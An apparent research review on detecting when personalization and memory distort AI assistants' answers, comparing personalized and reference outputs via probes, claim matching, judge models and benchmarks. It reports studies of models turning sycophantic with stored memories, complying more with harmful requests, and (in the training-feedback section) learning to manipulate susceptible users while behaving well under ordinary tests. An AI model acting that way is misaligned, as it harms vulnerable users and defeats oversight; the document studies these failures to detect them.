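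The probe clearly detects something useful, but it may only be the type of question. All of its positive examples are questions about the world and all of its negative examples are questions about the user, so a classifier that told these two types apart could score perfectly without detecting any distortion. The training examples don't include factual questions that the model answered correctly despite the user's history. Such questions are probably common in a real assistant, and a probe that flagged all of them would be useless. The woman's ibuprofen question is harder still, because a safe answer has to account for both a medical fact and her kidney disease.

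One version of the system removes personalization whenever the probe's output reaches a cut-off. The best cut-off ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 across models and personalization methods, so a provider would have to set it separately for each system.

Once trained, the probe needs only the personalized model's activations, so a live system can use it without running the reference model on every query.

### Comparing a model with and without an adapter

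With an adapter, a tester can compare activations on any text, even text unrelated to the user. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or repeating false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across samples for each of the first five tokens.

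They then translated these averages into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", although the web text was unrelated to that training. They also added the differences to the trained model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated the effect of the training and produced text that resembled the training data.

To test how informative these traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out each model's training. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when it had the traces and five test prompts, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts and no traces. Details were harder to find, and even with the traces the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. An inspector might therefore learn that an adapter concerns baking without finding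 the false fact it contains.

This kind of comparison could reveal a strong tendency in a single user's adapter before it causes a harmful answer. If the woman's adapter came mostly from chats about herbal medicine, the comparison might turn up words about herbs even when the model processes a news article. But most people discuss many subjects, and the traces faded when the training data were more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The study didn't test adapters for individual users, and testing one would expose the user's interests to whoever ran the test.

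The overall size of the change is probably a poor guide to whether it is harmful. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models with versions trained for particular domains and found only small differences in which neurons were active. A small overall change can still include a harmful one, so a tester needs to know what changed as well as how much.

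### What access each measure needs

| Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Log-probability difference | The probability of each token in a chosen text, with and without the user's data |
| KL divergence | The probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, from both models |
| Activation shift | Internal activations, with and without the user's data |
| Factuality probe | Internal activations with the user's data, plus labelled examples for training |
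| Adapter comparison | Internal activations with the adapter attached and detached |
| Embedding similarity or judge model | The text of both answers |

A provider can get word probabilities and internal activations for its own models, but an outside tester of a closed assistant may have only the text of its answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be applied directly to closed models. When an interface returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, a tester can roughly estimate the KL divergence if those tokens account for nearly all of the probability.

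A tester who can see only the models' text can still ask each model the same question many times and count the answers that give particular advice. If the reference model advises against stopping the tablets in 16 of 20 answers and the personalized model does so in 6 of 20, the probabilities of that advice are roughly 0.80 and 0.30. This method takes far more computation than scoring one text, and someone still has to classify the answers.

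Comparing embeddings takes less compute. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and the tester compares the lists using cosine similarity. But "you can stop your tablets" and "you can't stop your tablets" may have very close embeddings despite their opposite meanings, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) illustrates how sensitive embeddings are to form. The system monitors coding assistants for drift, which here means forgetting the user's instructions or repeating mistakes the user has pointed out. It compares each of the user's prompts with example sentences describing good and bad behaviour, rather than comparing an answer with a reference answer.

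Wang wrote 100 prompts to test the system, half of them meant to represent drift. The measure was AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random drift prompt as more suspect than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.51 when the example sentences were general maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness". Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks raised it to 0.79, mainly because their form then matched the prompts better.

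The AUC eventually reached 0.92, but only after Wang added ten examples based on test prompts that the system had misclassified, so 0.92 probably overstates how well the system classifies new prompts. The paper's abstract reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but a later section describes those results as still to come.

A judge model also needs only text, and it can compare what the two answers mean. It can report that one answer tells the woman to keep taking her tablets while the other gives her a plan for stopping. Neither a KL divergence nor an embedding similarity can express that difference.

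## Comparing the factual claims in the two answers

The usual way to compare what two answers assert has four steps:

1. Split each answer into single claims. "Salt and alcohol both raise blood pressure" becomes two claims.
2. Match the claims that concern the same point.
3. Label each matched pair as agreeing or contradicting, and label every unmatched claim as present in only one answer.
4. Flag the contradictions.

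Suppose the woman with high blood pressure asks, "Why are my readings normal now?" Her notes include her belief in hawthorn extract, and the two answers might contain these claims:

| Point | Reference answer | Personalized answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The tablets are the main reason. | Hawthorn extract is the main reason. | Contradicting |
| Salt | Eating less salt helps. | Cutting down on salt helps. | Agreeing |
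| Stopping the tablets | Blood pressure usually rises again when people stop. | | Only in the reference answer |
| Hibiscus tea | | Hibiscus tea may lower blood pressure slightly. | Only in the personalized answer |

The system would flag the claim about the main cause. A greeting such as "Hey", which distorted the KL divergence, contains no claim, so it has no effect here. But the system would not flag the missing sentence about stopping the tablets, which may be the one she most needs.

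### Splitting the answers and matching the claims

Language models usually split the answers into claims, and they make few mistakes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting the splits barely changed the final scores.

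The model that splits an answer may also replace a false statement with what it has learned is true, an error that is less obvious and could do more damage. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) studies this failure and warns that such a correction could hide a false claim from the check. If the splitter changed "hawthorn extract is the main reason" to "the tablets are the main reason", the two answers would agree and the system would raise no flag. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), the splitter has to copy claims word for word, which guards against this, but a copied claim such as "it usually rises again" may not make sense alone.

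Matching the claims in two answers is harder than splitting an answer into claims. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of texts on the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a scientific paper, and asked them to extract the statements that overlapped, conflicted or appeared in only one text. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted. The best model scored 61% for overlaps, 49% for conflicts and over 75% for unique statements.

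The models did much better when they received two sentences and only had to decide whether these conflicted. Their main difficulty was finding the conflicting sentences. This should be easier with two short answers from an assistant, because the texts in the study had about 20 unique statements on each side and only two conflicts on average. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned their reasoning modes off. Language models had also produced the answer key, and human checkers agreed with only 83% of its conflicts. The 49% is therefore a reason to be careful with long answers, but it isn't an estimate for a current assistant.

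A system can avoid matching by checking each claim against the whole of the other text. Oukelmoun and colleagues do this to find claims in a response that its source document doesn't support. They divide the document into passages of several lengths. For each passage, a small classifier estimates the probability that it supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. The claim's score is:

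s = (highest probability of support) − (highest probability of contradiction)

If the document doesn't address the claim, both probabilities are low and s is close to zero. The score for a response with n claims is:

F = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The system flags the response if F exceeds 0.5, and a single claim with s at or below zero sets F to 1.

In a drift check, the reference answer would replace the source document, and the formula would penalize new information almost as heavily as contradictions. Suppose a personalized answer makes three claims. The reference answer supports two of them, which score 0.9 each, and doesn't mention the third, a warning about the woman's kidneys, which scores 0.01. F is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3), or about 0.80, and the system flags the answer. Penalizing additions is reasonable for a summary, which shouldn't add anything to its source, but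 additions often make a personalized answer better. A drift check should therefore count contradictions and additions separately.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured judging errors in the setup that a drift check needs. A judge model received a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and decided whether the reference supported the second answer fully, partly or not at all.

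Zhang used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, to test whether judges detect contradictions. For each question, the reference answer was paired once with a copy of itself and once with an incorrect answer. Four judges that split the second answer in each pair into claims labelled 96% to 98% of the pairs correctly. Copies are easy to recognize, so all the errors may have been on incorrect answers. In that case, the error rate for incorrect answers would be twice the overall rate, or about 7.5% for the least accurate judge.

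*ConflictScore* (2026), which compares claims with documents, reports accuracy above 90% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether or not the evidence conflicted. The researchers examined 50 errors and traced 28 to faulty labels in the test data. A single verdict can still be unreliable. When *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) repeated a check of claims against cited passages, 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed.

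To test omissions, Zhang used questions with several correct answers from another benchmark, ASQA, and included only the first half of those answers in the second answer. The table shows how often each judge recognized the shortened answer as incomplete:

| Judge | Split the second answer | Split neither answer | Split the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70% | 95% |
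| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 46.5% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Every claim in a shortened answer can be true, so a judge that checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. To catch the missing sentence about stopping the tablets, a judge has to take that claim from the reference answer and search the whole personalized answer for it. Part of the gap between the first two columns may come from the prompts, because only the prompt for the judges that split neither answer mentioned completeness.

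Judges that split both answers into claims in one call recognized 52% to 80% of the shortened answers, fewer than when they split only the reference. Separate checks for contradictions and omissions may therefore work better than a combined check.

Omissions are also harder to interpret. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a good answer can leave out a lot. When Zhang replaced the copied references with full answers written by a language model, the judges that split the reference labelled most of those answers incomplete. A drift check that flagged every omission would have the same problem, since two good answers rarely include the same points. PRISK's score for narrowed options partly avoids this by counting only suggestions that are useful to the user. A check on factual claims needs a similar filter, so that it reports the missing sentence about the tablets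 and ignores a missing tip about salt.

### What a contradiction can mean

A contradiction shows that the two answers can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The personalization-induced hallucinations that Sun and colleagues define are the cases in which only the reference model is right:

Hall(x,u) = 1 if arg max p(y|x,u) ≠ y* and arg max p(y|x) = y*

Hall(x,u) = 0 otherwise

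Here y* is the correct answer, and "arg max" means the answer y with the highest probability. The definition covers one of four possible cases:

| Case | Hall(x,u) | What the detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0 | Agreement, so no flag |
| Only the reference model right | 1 | A contradiction |
| Only the personalized model right | 0 | A contradiction |
| Both models wrong | 0 | No flag if they make the same mistake, a contradiction if they make different ones |

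"Right" has to mean right for this user. Because of the woman's kidney disease, her ibuprofen question belongs in the third row.

The detector can't distinguish the second row from the third. Suppose it flags 100 answers and the system replaces each with the reference answer. If only the reference model was right in 90 cases and only the personalized model was right in the other 10, the replacement corrects 90 answers and makes 10 wrong. If the split is 50 to 50, it introduces as many errors as it corrects. The value of a flag therefore depends on how often each case occurs.

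### PFQABench: histories chosen to mislead

Sun and colleagues built PFQABench, a set of 1,000 questions for 500 users, each with an invented or recorded chat history. Each user has one personal question, which requires the history to answer, and one factual question, which doesn't. The factual questions come from two existing benchmarks and require the model to combine several facts.

The researchers personalized three models in four ways and tested them on half of the questions, with a judge model comparing each answer with the correct one. These are the percentages of factual questions that the personalized models answered correctly:

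| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved past chats (RAG) | 8.8 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
| A profile summary and a past chat (PAG) | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Past messages and an analysis of how the user differs from others (DPL) | 12.0 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| A summary updated over successive parts of the history (LLM-TRSR) | 17.6 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

These scores don't measure how often personalization causes errors in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to cause them. For each past conversation, software retrieved the ten most similar factual questions. It then ranked each user's questions by how often it had retrieved them and how closely they matched a conversation, and kept the top 100, from which the researchers sampled one. Someone who had often discussed films would tend to get a question about films that her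 chats couldn't answer. Few of the questions people ask an assistant would match their history so closely.

The prompts may also have lowered the scores. The prompt for retrieved chats included the instruction to "answer the question based on the relevant chat history", although the history didn't contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction might have tried to derive an answer from the history anyway or replied that it couldn't find one.

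The main results also don't include a run without user data, so a wrong answer could belong in either the second or the fourth row of the four-case table. There is indirect evidence that many belong in the second row. When Sun and colleagues used their correction method to remove the effect of personalization inside the model, accuracy rose to between 75% and 86% in 11 of the 12 combinations.

They also simulated what happens when people learn from a personalized model. Two small Llama models played the student and four larger models played the teacher, which gave eight pairs. The researchers removed questions the student could already answer and sampled 100 of the rest. The student asked follow-up questions until it indicated that it understood, then answered the original question. Students with personalized teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average than students with standard teachers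 (p = 0.016).

The two groups of teachers also had different instructions. The standard teachers had to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teachers had to answer concisely from the chat history. A short explanation could give a student less to learn from even if the history did no harm. Applying the correction method to the personalized teachers raised accuracy by 7.0%, which suggests that the history caused part of the drop, although the correction may also have weakened the instruction to be concise. The simulation is a reason to test the effect on human learners, but the 10.5% is not an estimate of what they would lose.

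### When accurate memories change correct answers

An accurate memory can lead a model to a false answer. Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemAdapter* with 75 questions, 25 from each of three benchmarks on the misuse of memory. They reviewed the questions by hand and rewrote some so that every memory was accurate and relevant, but the answer depended only on the question and the evidence supplied with it. The model answered each question with and without the memory, with everything else unchanged.

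Accuracy was 96.0% without memory and 77.3% with it. Of the answers that were correct without memory, 19.4% became wrong. These three percentages are enough to fill in the four-case table:

- Without memory, 96.0% of 75 is 72 correct answers and 3 wrong ones.
- With memory, 77.3% of 75 is 58 correct answers.
- Of the 72 correct answers, 19.4%, or 14, became wrong, and the other 58 stayed correct.

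Both models were right on 58 questions and both were wrong on 3. Only the reference model was right on the other 14. A perfect claim comparison would therefore have flagged 14 harmful changes and no helpful ones, since there were none. In all 14 cases, the personalized model's answer followed the memory, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

But the design allowed almost no helpful changes, because the researchers had excluded memories that could settle an answer and only three answers were wrong to begin with. A real user's notes will sometimes contain the deciding fact, as the woman's note about her kidneys does.

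### How extracted memories amplify a user's mistakes

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested memories of users who held mistaken beliefs. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, a language model generated a mistaken belief that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two language models then simulated a conversation in which the user asserted that belief and the assistant politely corrected it.

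Five models then answered the original question with no context, with the full chat, or with memories that a commercial system had extracted from the chat. The researchers tested three such systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that switched to the wrong answer the user favoured. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
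|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row isn't zero, presumably because a model sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again. On science and medicine, the full chat had no visible effect beyond this variation.

The science and medicine column is a better guide to factual drift than the moral dilemmas, which have only two options and whose correct option reflects what crowd workers considered right. A model may also treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect, but it has less reason to defer to a mistake about physics. The increases on science and medicine questions are small for GPT-5.2 but larger for other models. Qwen 3.5's rate, for example, rose from 3.5% with the full chat to 14.4% with Mem0.

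The extracted memories did more harm than the full chat because they often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. If the woman said hawthorn extract had cured her and the assistant replied that her tablets were the more likely cause, the system might store only "believes hawthorn extract lowered her blood pressure". The full chat would also have given the model the assistant's reply.

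Several of the researchers' tests support this explanation. With the same minimal prompt, 27.7% of answers to the moral dilemmas were sycophantic when the model received extracted memories, compared with 12.6% when it received the chat text. In another test, the simulated assistant either supported the user's mistaken view or challenged it. With Zep, which also stores what the assistant said, challenging the view reduced sycophancy on the moral dilemmas from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, which extracts mainly from the user's messages, the rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake, because the correction was then in the user's own words.

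The researchers also relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would process them too. This lowered its rate on the moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 20.3%, although the stored notes then mixed up who had said what. Replacing the extracted memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered the rate to 12.8%. The summary was about as short as the memories, so their short length alone doesn't explain the problem.

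Memories can also correct a model. When the simulated user held the right view, memories from Mem0 and MemOS turned about 87% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on the moral dilemmas into right ones, and 38% to 40% of those on science and medicine. The figure for the dilemmas is imprecise because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 wrong without context. A detector would flag these corrections just as it flags harmful changes, even though only the personalized model was right. How many flags point to real errors therefore depends partly on how often users are right about what they discuss.

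### The cardiologist's two questions

Ning and colleagues describe an assistant that remembers its user is a cardiologist. When she asks about a new treatment guideline, the memory should change the wording of the explanation. The assistant can use professional terms, focus on clinical distinctions and skip the introduction a patient would need. Later, she prefers treatment A for a patient, but the evidence about that patient supports treatment B. Her profession can still affect how the assistant explains the choice, but it shouldn't affect which treatment it recommends.

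Comparing the claims would show no contradiction in the explanation of the guideline, although an omission check might report the missing introduction. If the reference answer recommended B for the patient and the personalized answer recommended A, the system would flag the contradiction.

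## Comparing how the two answers handle risk

Two answers can agree on every fact and still differ in how safe they are to follow. Both answers to the woman with high blood pressure could correctly state that blood pressure usually rises again when people stop their tablets. One could then refer her to her prescriber, while the other gives her a schedule for stopping. A schedule isn't a factual claim, so comparing the answers' claims might not reveal the problem.

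A comparison of risk handling looks at five features of each answer:

- whether it refuses the request or complies with it
- which warnings it includes
- whether it advises the user to seek help, and from whom
- how much confidence it expresses
- whether it endorses the user's plan

*PSG-Agent* (2025), a proposed safety filter for AI agents, has four outcomes: allow, allow with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, and refuse. The outcome depends on a risk score from 0 to 100, which is based on the user's profile as well as the query. A drift check could label both models' answers with the same four outcomes to record small shifts that a yes-or-no label would miss.

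For the woman's question about stopping her tablets, the comparison looks like this:

| Feature | Reference answer | Personalized answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Advises against stopping on her own | Gives her a two-week plan |
| Warnings | The tablets may be the reason for the normal readings | None |
| Seeking help | Talk to the prescriber | None |
| Confidence | Says only that the tablets "may" be the reason | Presents the plan without any doubt |
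| Endorsement | None | Her wish to rely less on medication "makes sense" |

All five changes make the answer less safe. The answers to her ibuprofen question show the opposite pattern. The personalized answer advises against the drug, adds a warning about her kidneys, sends her to a pharmacist and doesn't endorse her plan, and it is about as confident as the reference answer. If each change counts as one point, the two cases get similar scores, 5 and 4. If less safe changes count as negative and safer ones as positive, the scores are −5 and +4. A detector that uses the direction would flag only the plan for stopping the tablets.

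The comparison has to measure which answer is safer for this user, and that isn't always the more cautious one. A cardiologist who asks about a drug doesn't need to be told to consult a cardiologist, so leaving out that advice doesn't make the answer less safe for her. Six warnings in an answer about a mild headache make it more cautious, but they may frighten someone with health anxiety without helping anyone.

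### How a judge model scores the answers

A judge model can score each answer separately or compare the two side by side. In separate scoring, the judge receives the query with one answer at a time and rates each feature. The system then subtracts the reference answer's scores from the personalized answer's. The scores can show whether an answer is dangerous or only slightly worse than the other, but they are coarse. On a five-point scale, both answers might get a 4 even though only one mentions the prescriber.

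A side-by-side comparison makes such an omission easier to notice, but the judge can rate one answer as safer even when neither is safe. The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so the system can repeat the comparison with the order reversed and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. It can then score the answers separately to measure how serious the difference is.

The judge's verdict also depends on what it is told about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common questions about health and money without any information about the user. They then had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. They told o3 to consider how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate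 safeguards.

Professionals with experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles for three levels of vulnerability. The most vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, debt and isolation. For them, the score for the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile. For the least vulnerable users, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop appeared for all three models and both subjects.

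A judge that hasn't seen the woman's notes could make the same mistake with ibuprofen and rate the reference answer as safe. But if the judge sees her notes, they could influence it the same way they influence the personalized model. One precaution would be to give the judge the facts in her notes, such as her kidney disease, and leave out her opinions, such as her distrust of doctors.

### Harmful requests with and without memories

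Some requests are dangerous no matter who makes them, so a judge needs to know little about the user. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such requests in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* to test whether harmless memories make a model more willing to comply. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has 750 harmful queries, most of them from existing safety tests, in eight categories that include self-harm, medical advice, financial crime and abuse.

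The memories came from the conversation histories of ten invented users, who talked about their routines, hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each query. Five models answered the queries with and without the memories, using the same prompt template both times, so different instructions can't explain the results.

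An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and gave details that someone could act on. Human annotators reviewed 160 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them on 96.3%. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with the lowest and highest results from the five memory systems:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Relative rise |
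|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 to 29.3 | 69.0% to 102.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 26.8 to 29.7 | 15.8% to 28.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 to 24.9 | 69.3% to 112.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 to 22.2 | 61.6% to 157.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 to 30.9 | 137.9% to 243.7% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, but the relative increases depend heavily on the starting rate. GPT-4o mini has the smallest relative increases partly because it gave harmful answers most often without memory. With memory, its rates are close to GPT-4o's.

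The changes also vary more by category than the averages show. For medical requests, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.0% to between 15.4% and 20.1%. For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 1.0% to between 20.4% and 39.8%. GPT-4o mini's rate for abuse fell slightly with four of the five memory systems. Each category's baseline is imprecise because it seems to be based on one answer to each of 100 queries, or 50 for privacy.

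Guo and colleagues argue that systems do more damage when they store detailed memories than when they store abstract ones, as Mem0 does. Mem0 had the lowest rate for four of the models, but with GPT-4o the lowest was A-Mem's, which they class as a detailed system. The amount of memory had a more consistent effect. With GPT-4o mini and LDAgent, the rate rose from 25.1% with one retrieved memory to 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to three memories raised it from 28.1% to 33.6%.

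GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current assistants. But DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the five models, had the largest rises. Later tests with other measures also found effects of memory. For example, Bensal and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was more sycophantic with extracted memories.

A refusal is usually the right answer to a PS-Bench query, so comparison with the reference model should work well here, except where both models comply. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 26.8% of the queries with Mem0 and 23.1% without memory. If it failed on largely the same queries both times, a detector that looked for a change from refusal to compliance could miss up to 86% of its harmful personalized answers.

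PS-Bench also tests only one of the five features. An answer that refused to help but dropped the advice to call a doctor would pass, because the judge counts harmful compliance but not missing advice.

### How a harmless memory can excuse a harmful request

Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation". A model has to infer why someone is asking, and a true, harmless memory about the user can suggest an innocent reason. In their example, an assistant has a stored memory that a user goes hiking, so it treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. The user hasn't tried to trick the model, and nobody has tampered with the memory.

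To find out which memories have this effect, the researchers generated extra conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money worries and loneliness. They added these to the histories of users they suited and repeated the harmful queries. Harmful answers increased mainly where the theme matched the request, such as money worries and requests about financial crime. In other categories the rate stayed about the same or fell. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, the average across all categories barely changed, from 28.6% to 29.2%, so a provider tracking only the average would have missed the pattern.

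If this finding holds for ordinary advice, the woman's notes about doctors and natural remedies are most likely to affect the answers to her medical questions and should matter little when she asks about a suspicious investment. A provider that can't run the reference model on every query could prioritize queries where the retrieved memories and the risk concern the same subject.

Guo and colleagues also looked for intent legitimation in Qwen3-8B's internal activations. They found a direction that separated known harmful requests from known harmless ones. When they added memories to a harmful query, its activations moved toward the harmless group. This fits their explanation, but the experiment had no control for the effect of adding harmless text. Even a paragraph unrelated to the user might move the activations the same way. They also found that reminding the model not to use memories as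 an excuse reduced harmful answers, which is more direct evidence of intent legitimation.

In a further test, a language model wrote 1,986 harmful queries that fitted each user's life and were worded as the user might word them. Qwen3-235B's average rate without memory was 11.4%, about the same as for the original queries. Adding memory raised it to 25.4%, compared with 22.4% for the original queries. For GPT-4o mini, memory added about 5 percentage points with either set of queries, so the personal wording didn't strengthen the effect of memory in every model.

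The effect also varied between users. With Qwen3-235B, the rate rose most for Deborah, from 15.8% to 37.1%. She had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. For Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine, the rate rose from 6.6% to 13.9%. An average over all users would understate the risk to someone like Deborah.

### Agreement with users in real histories

The users in PS-Bench are invented, and few people ask an assistant for help with a crime. Jain and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn State, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and used test questions about everyday conflicts. They measured endorsement, the last of the five features.

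The researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote each post as a short question that any student might ask, ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". Five models answered with no context, with synthetic conversations, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those real conversations.

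An answer counted as sycophantic if the judge, GPT-4o, found no suggestion in it that the user had done something wrong. This test is lenient, since a single hint of criticism is enough to pass. The first column of numbers below gives the percentage of sycophantic answers without context, and the others give the change in percentage points. "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

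| Model | No context | Memory profile | Real conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +45 | +12 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +33 | +2 (ns) | −1 (ns) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | +3 (ns) | +5 (ns) | −9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | −6 (ns) | +25 | +15 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy more than doubled, from 30% to around 75%. Both Gemini and Claude changed much more with the short profile than with the conversations it came from. The profile also came with instructions to use the student's personality traits in the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's data. So a provider whose memory feature raised sycophancy this much might start by testing the feature's instructions.

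When the researchers analysed all types of context together, the memory profile raised GPT-5.1's sycophancy by a small but significant 6 points. Synthetic conversations lowered it by 9, so the gap between the two conditions was about 15 points. The choice of reference therefore affects whether GPT-5.1 appears to have a problem, although a short profile and a long conversation differ in more than the information they give about the user.

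The judge also has limits. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers, while the annotators agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. The sample included answers written without context and with real conversations, but none written with memory profiles, where the largest changes occurred. Some of the rewritten questions also leave room for disagreement. In one, a person wants quiet time at home after work, and a sensible friend might say they did nothing wrong.

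The memory profiles were made with a simple method, and commercial assistants may use different ones. The students had talked only to GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other models received conversations the students had had with a different model. The sample was too small to show which topics in a student's history caused the change.

A separate part of the study shows how an average can hide changes in both directions. The students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding their conversations to the model's context did not significantly change the average rating, but the students gave the explanations with and without that context different ratings 48% of the time. The match became closer mainly when the model could infer a student's views accurately.

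Jain and colleagues propose comparing answers with and without context as an automatic way to detect sycophancy and drift. Their results support using this comparison for models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers often differ between the two conditions. It would be less useful for GPT-4.1 Mini, which took the user's side in 73% of cases when given no information about the user.

### An earlier warning from training on user ratings

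Training on user feedback, like memory, can lead a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem hard to find with ordinary tests.

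A real product had a milder problem with user ratings in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update affected users in general, so this case doesn't confirm the more worrying result about susceptible people.

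Training of this kind changes the shared model, so the reference model has the same habit. A comparison can still reveal the habit if the signs that a user is susceptible are in the personalized model's memory of her, because the reference model isn't given that memory and will probably answer properly. If she writes in the query that she is desperate and will try anything, both models may take advantage of her, and the comparison will then show no difference.

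### When the user's data make advice safer

For many questions, a safe answer depends on knowing the user, even though the evidence so far makes memory look dangerous. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure this dependence. It has 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in seven areas that include health, money, work and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm.

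Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. GPT-4o saw the profile even when the model that wrote the answer hadn't. The average of the three scores rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it, a reported improvement of 43.2%. All six models improved. On 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with those of human annotators (r = 0.92).

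The 43.2% rise in the average score overstates the evidence for safety in the narrow sense. Two of the three scores measure empathy and fit with the user's situation, and a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly score well on fit. The average doesn't show how much of the rise came from better handling of risk. The models were also mostly small, and the strongest, GPT-4o, has long had successors.

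*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a later benchmark for models that process images, found a similar pattern. Adding the user's background raised the average scores of eight models on all five measures of safety. Without it, the models could often identify a visible hazard but didn't connect it to the user's particular vulnerability. They tended to give stock advice such as "consult a professional", which a detector that only counted warnings would have scored as safe.

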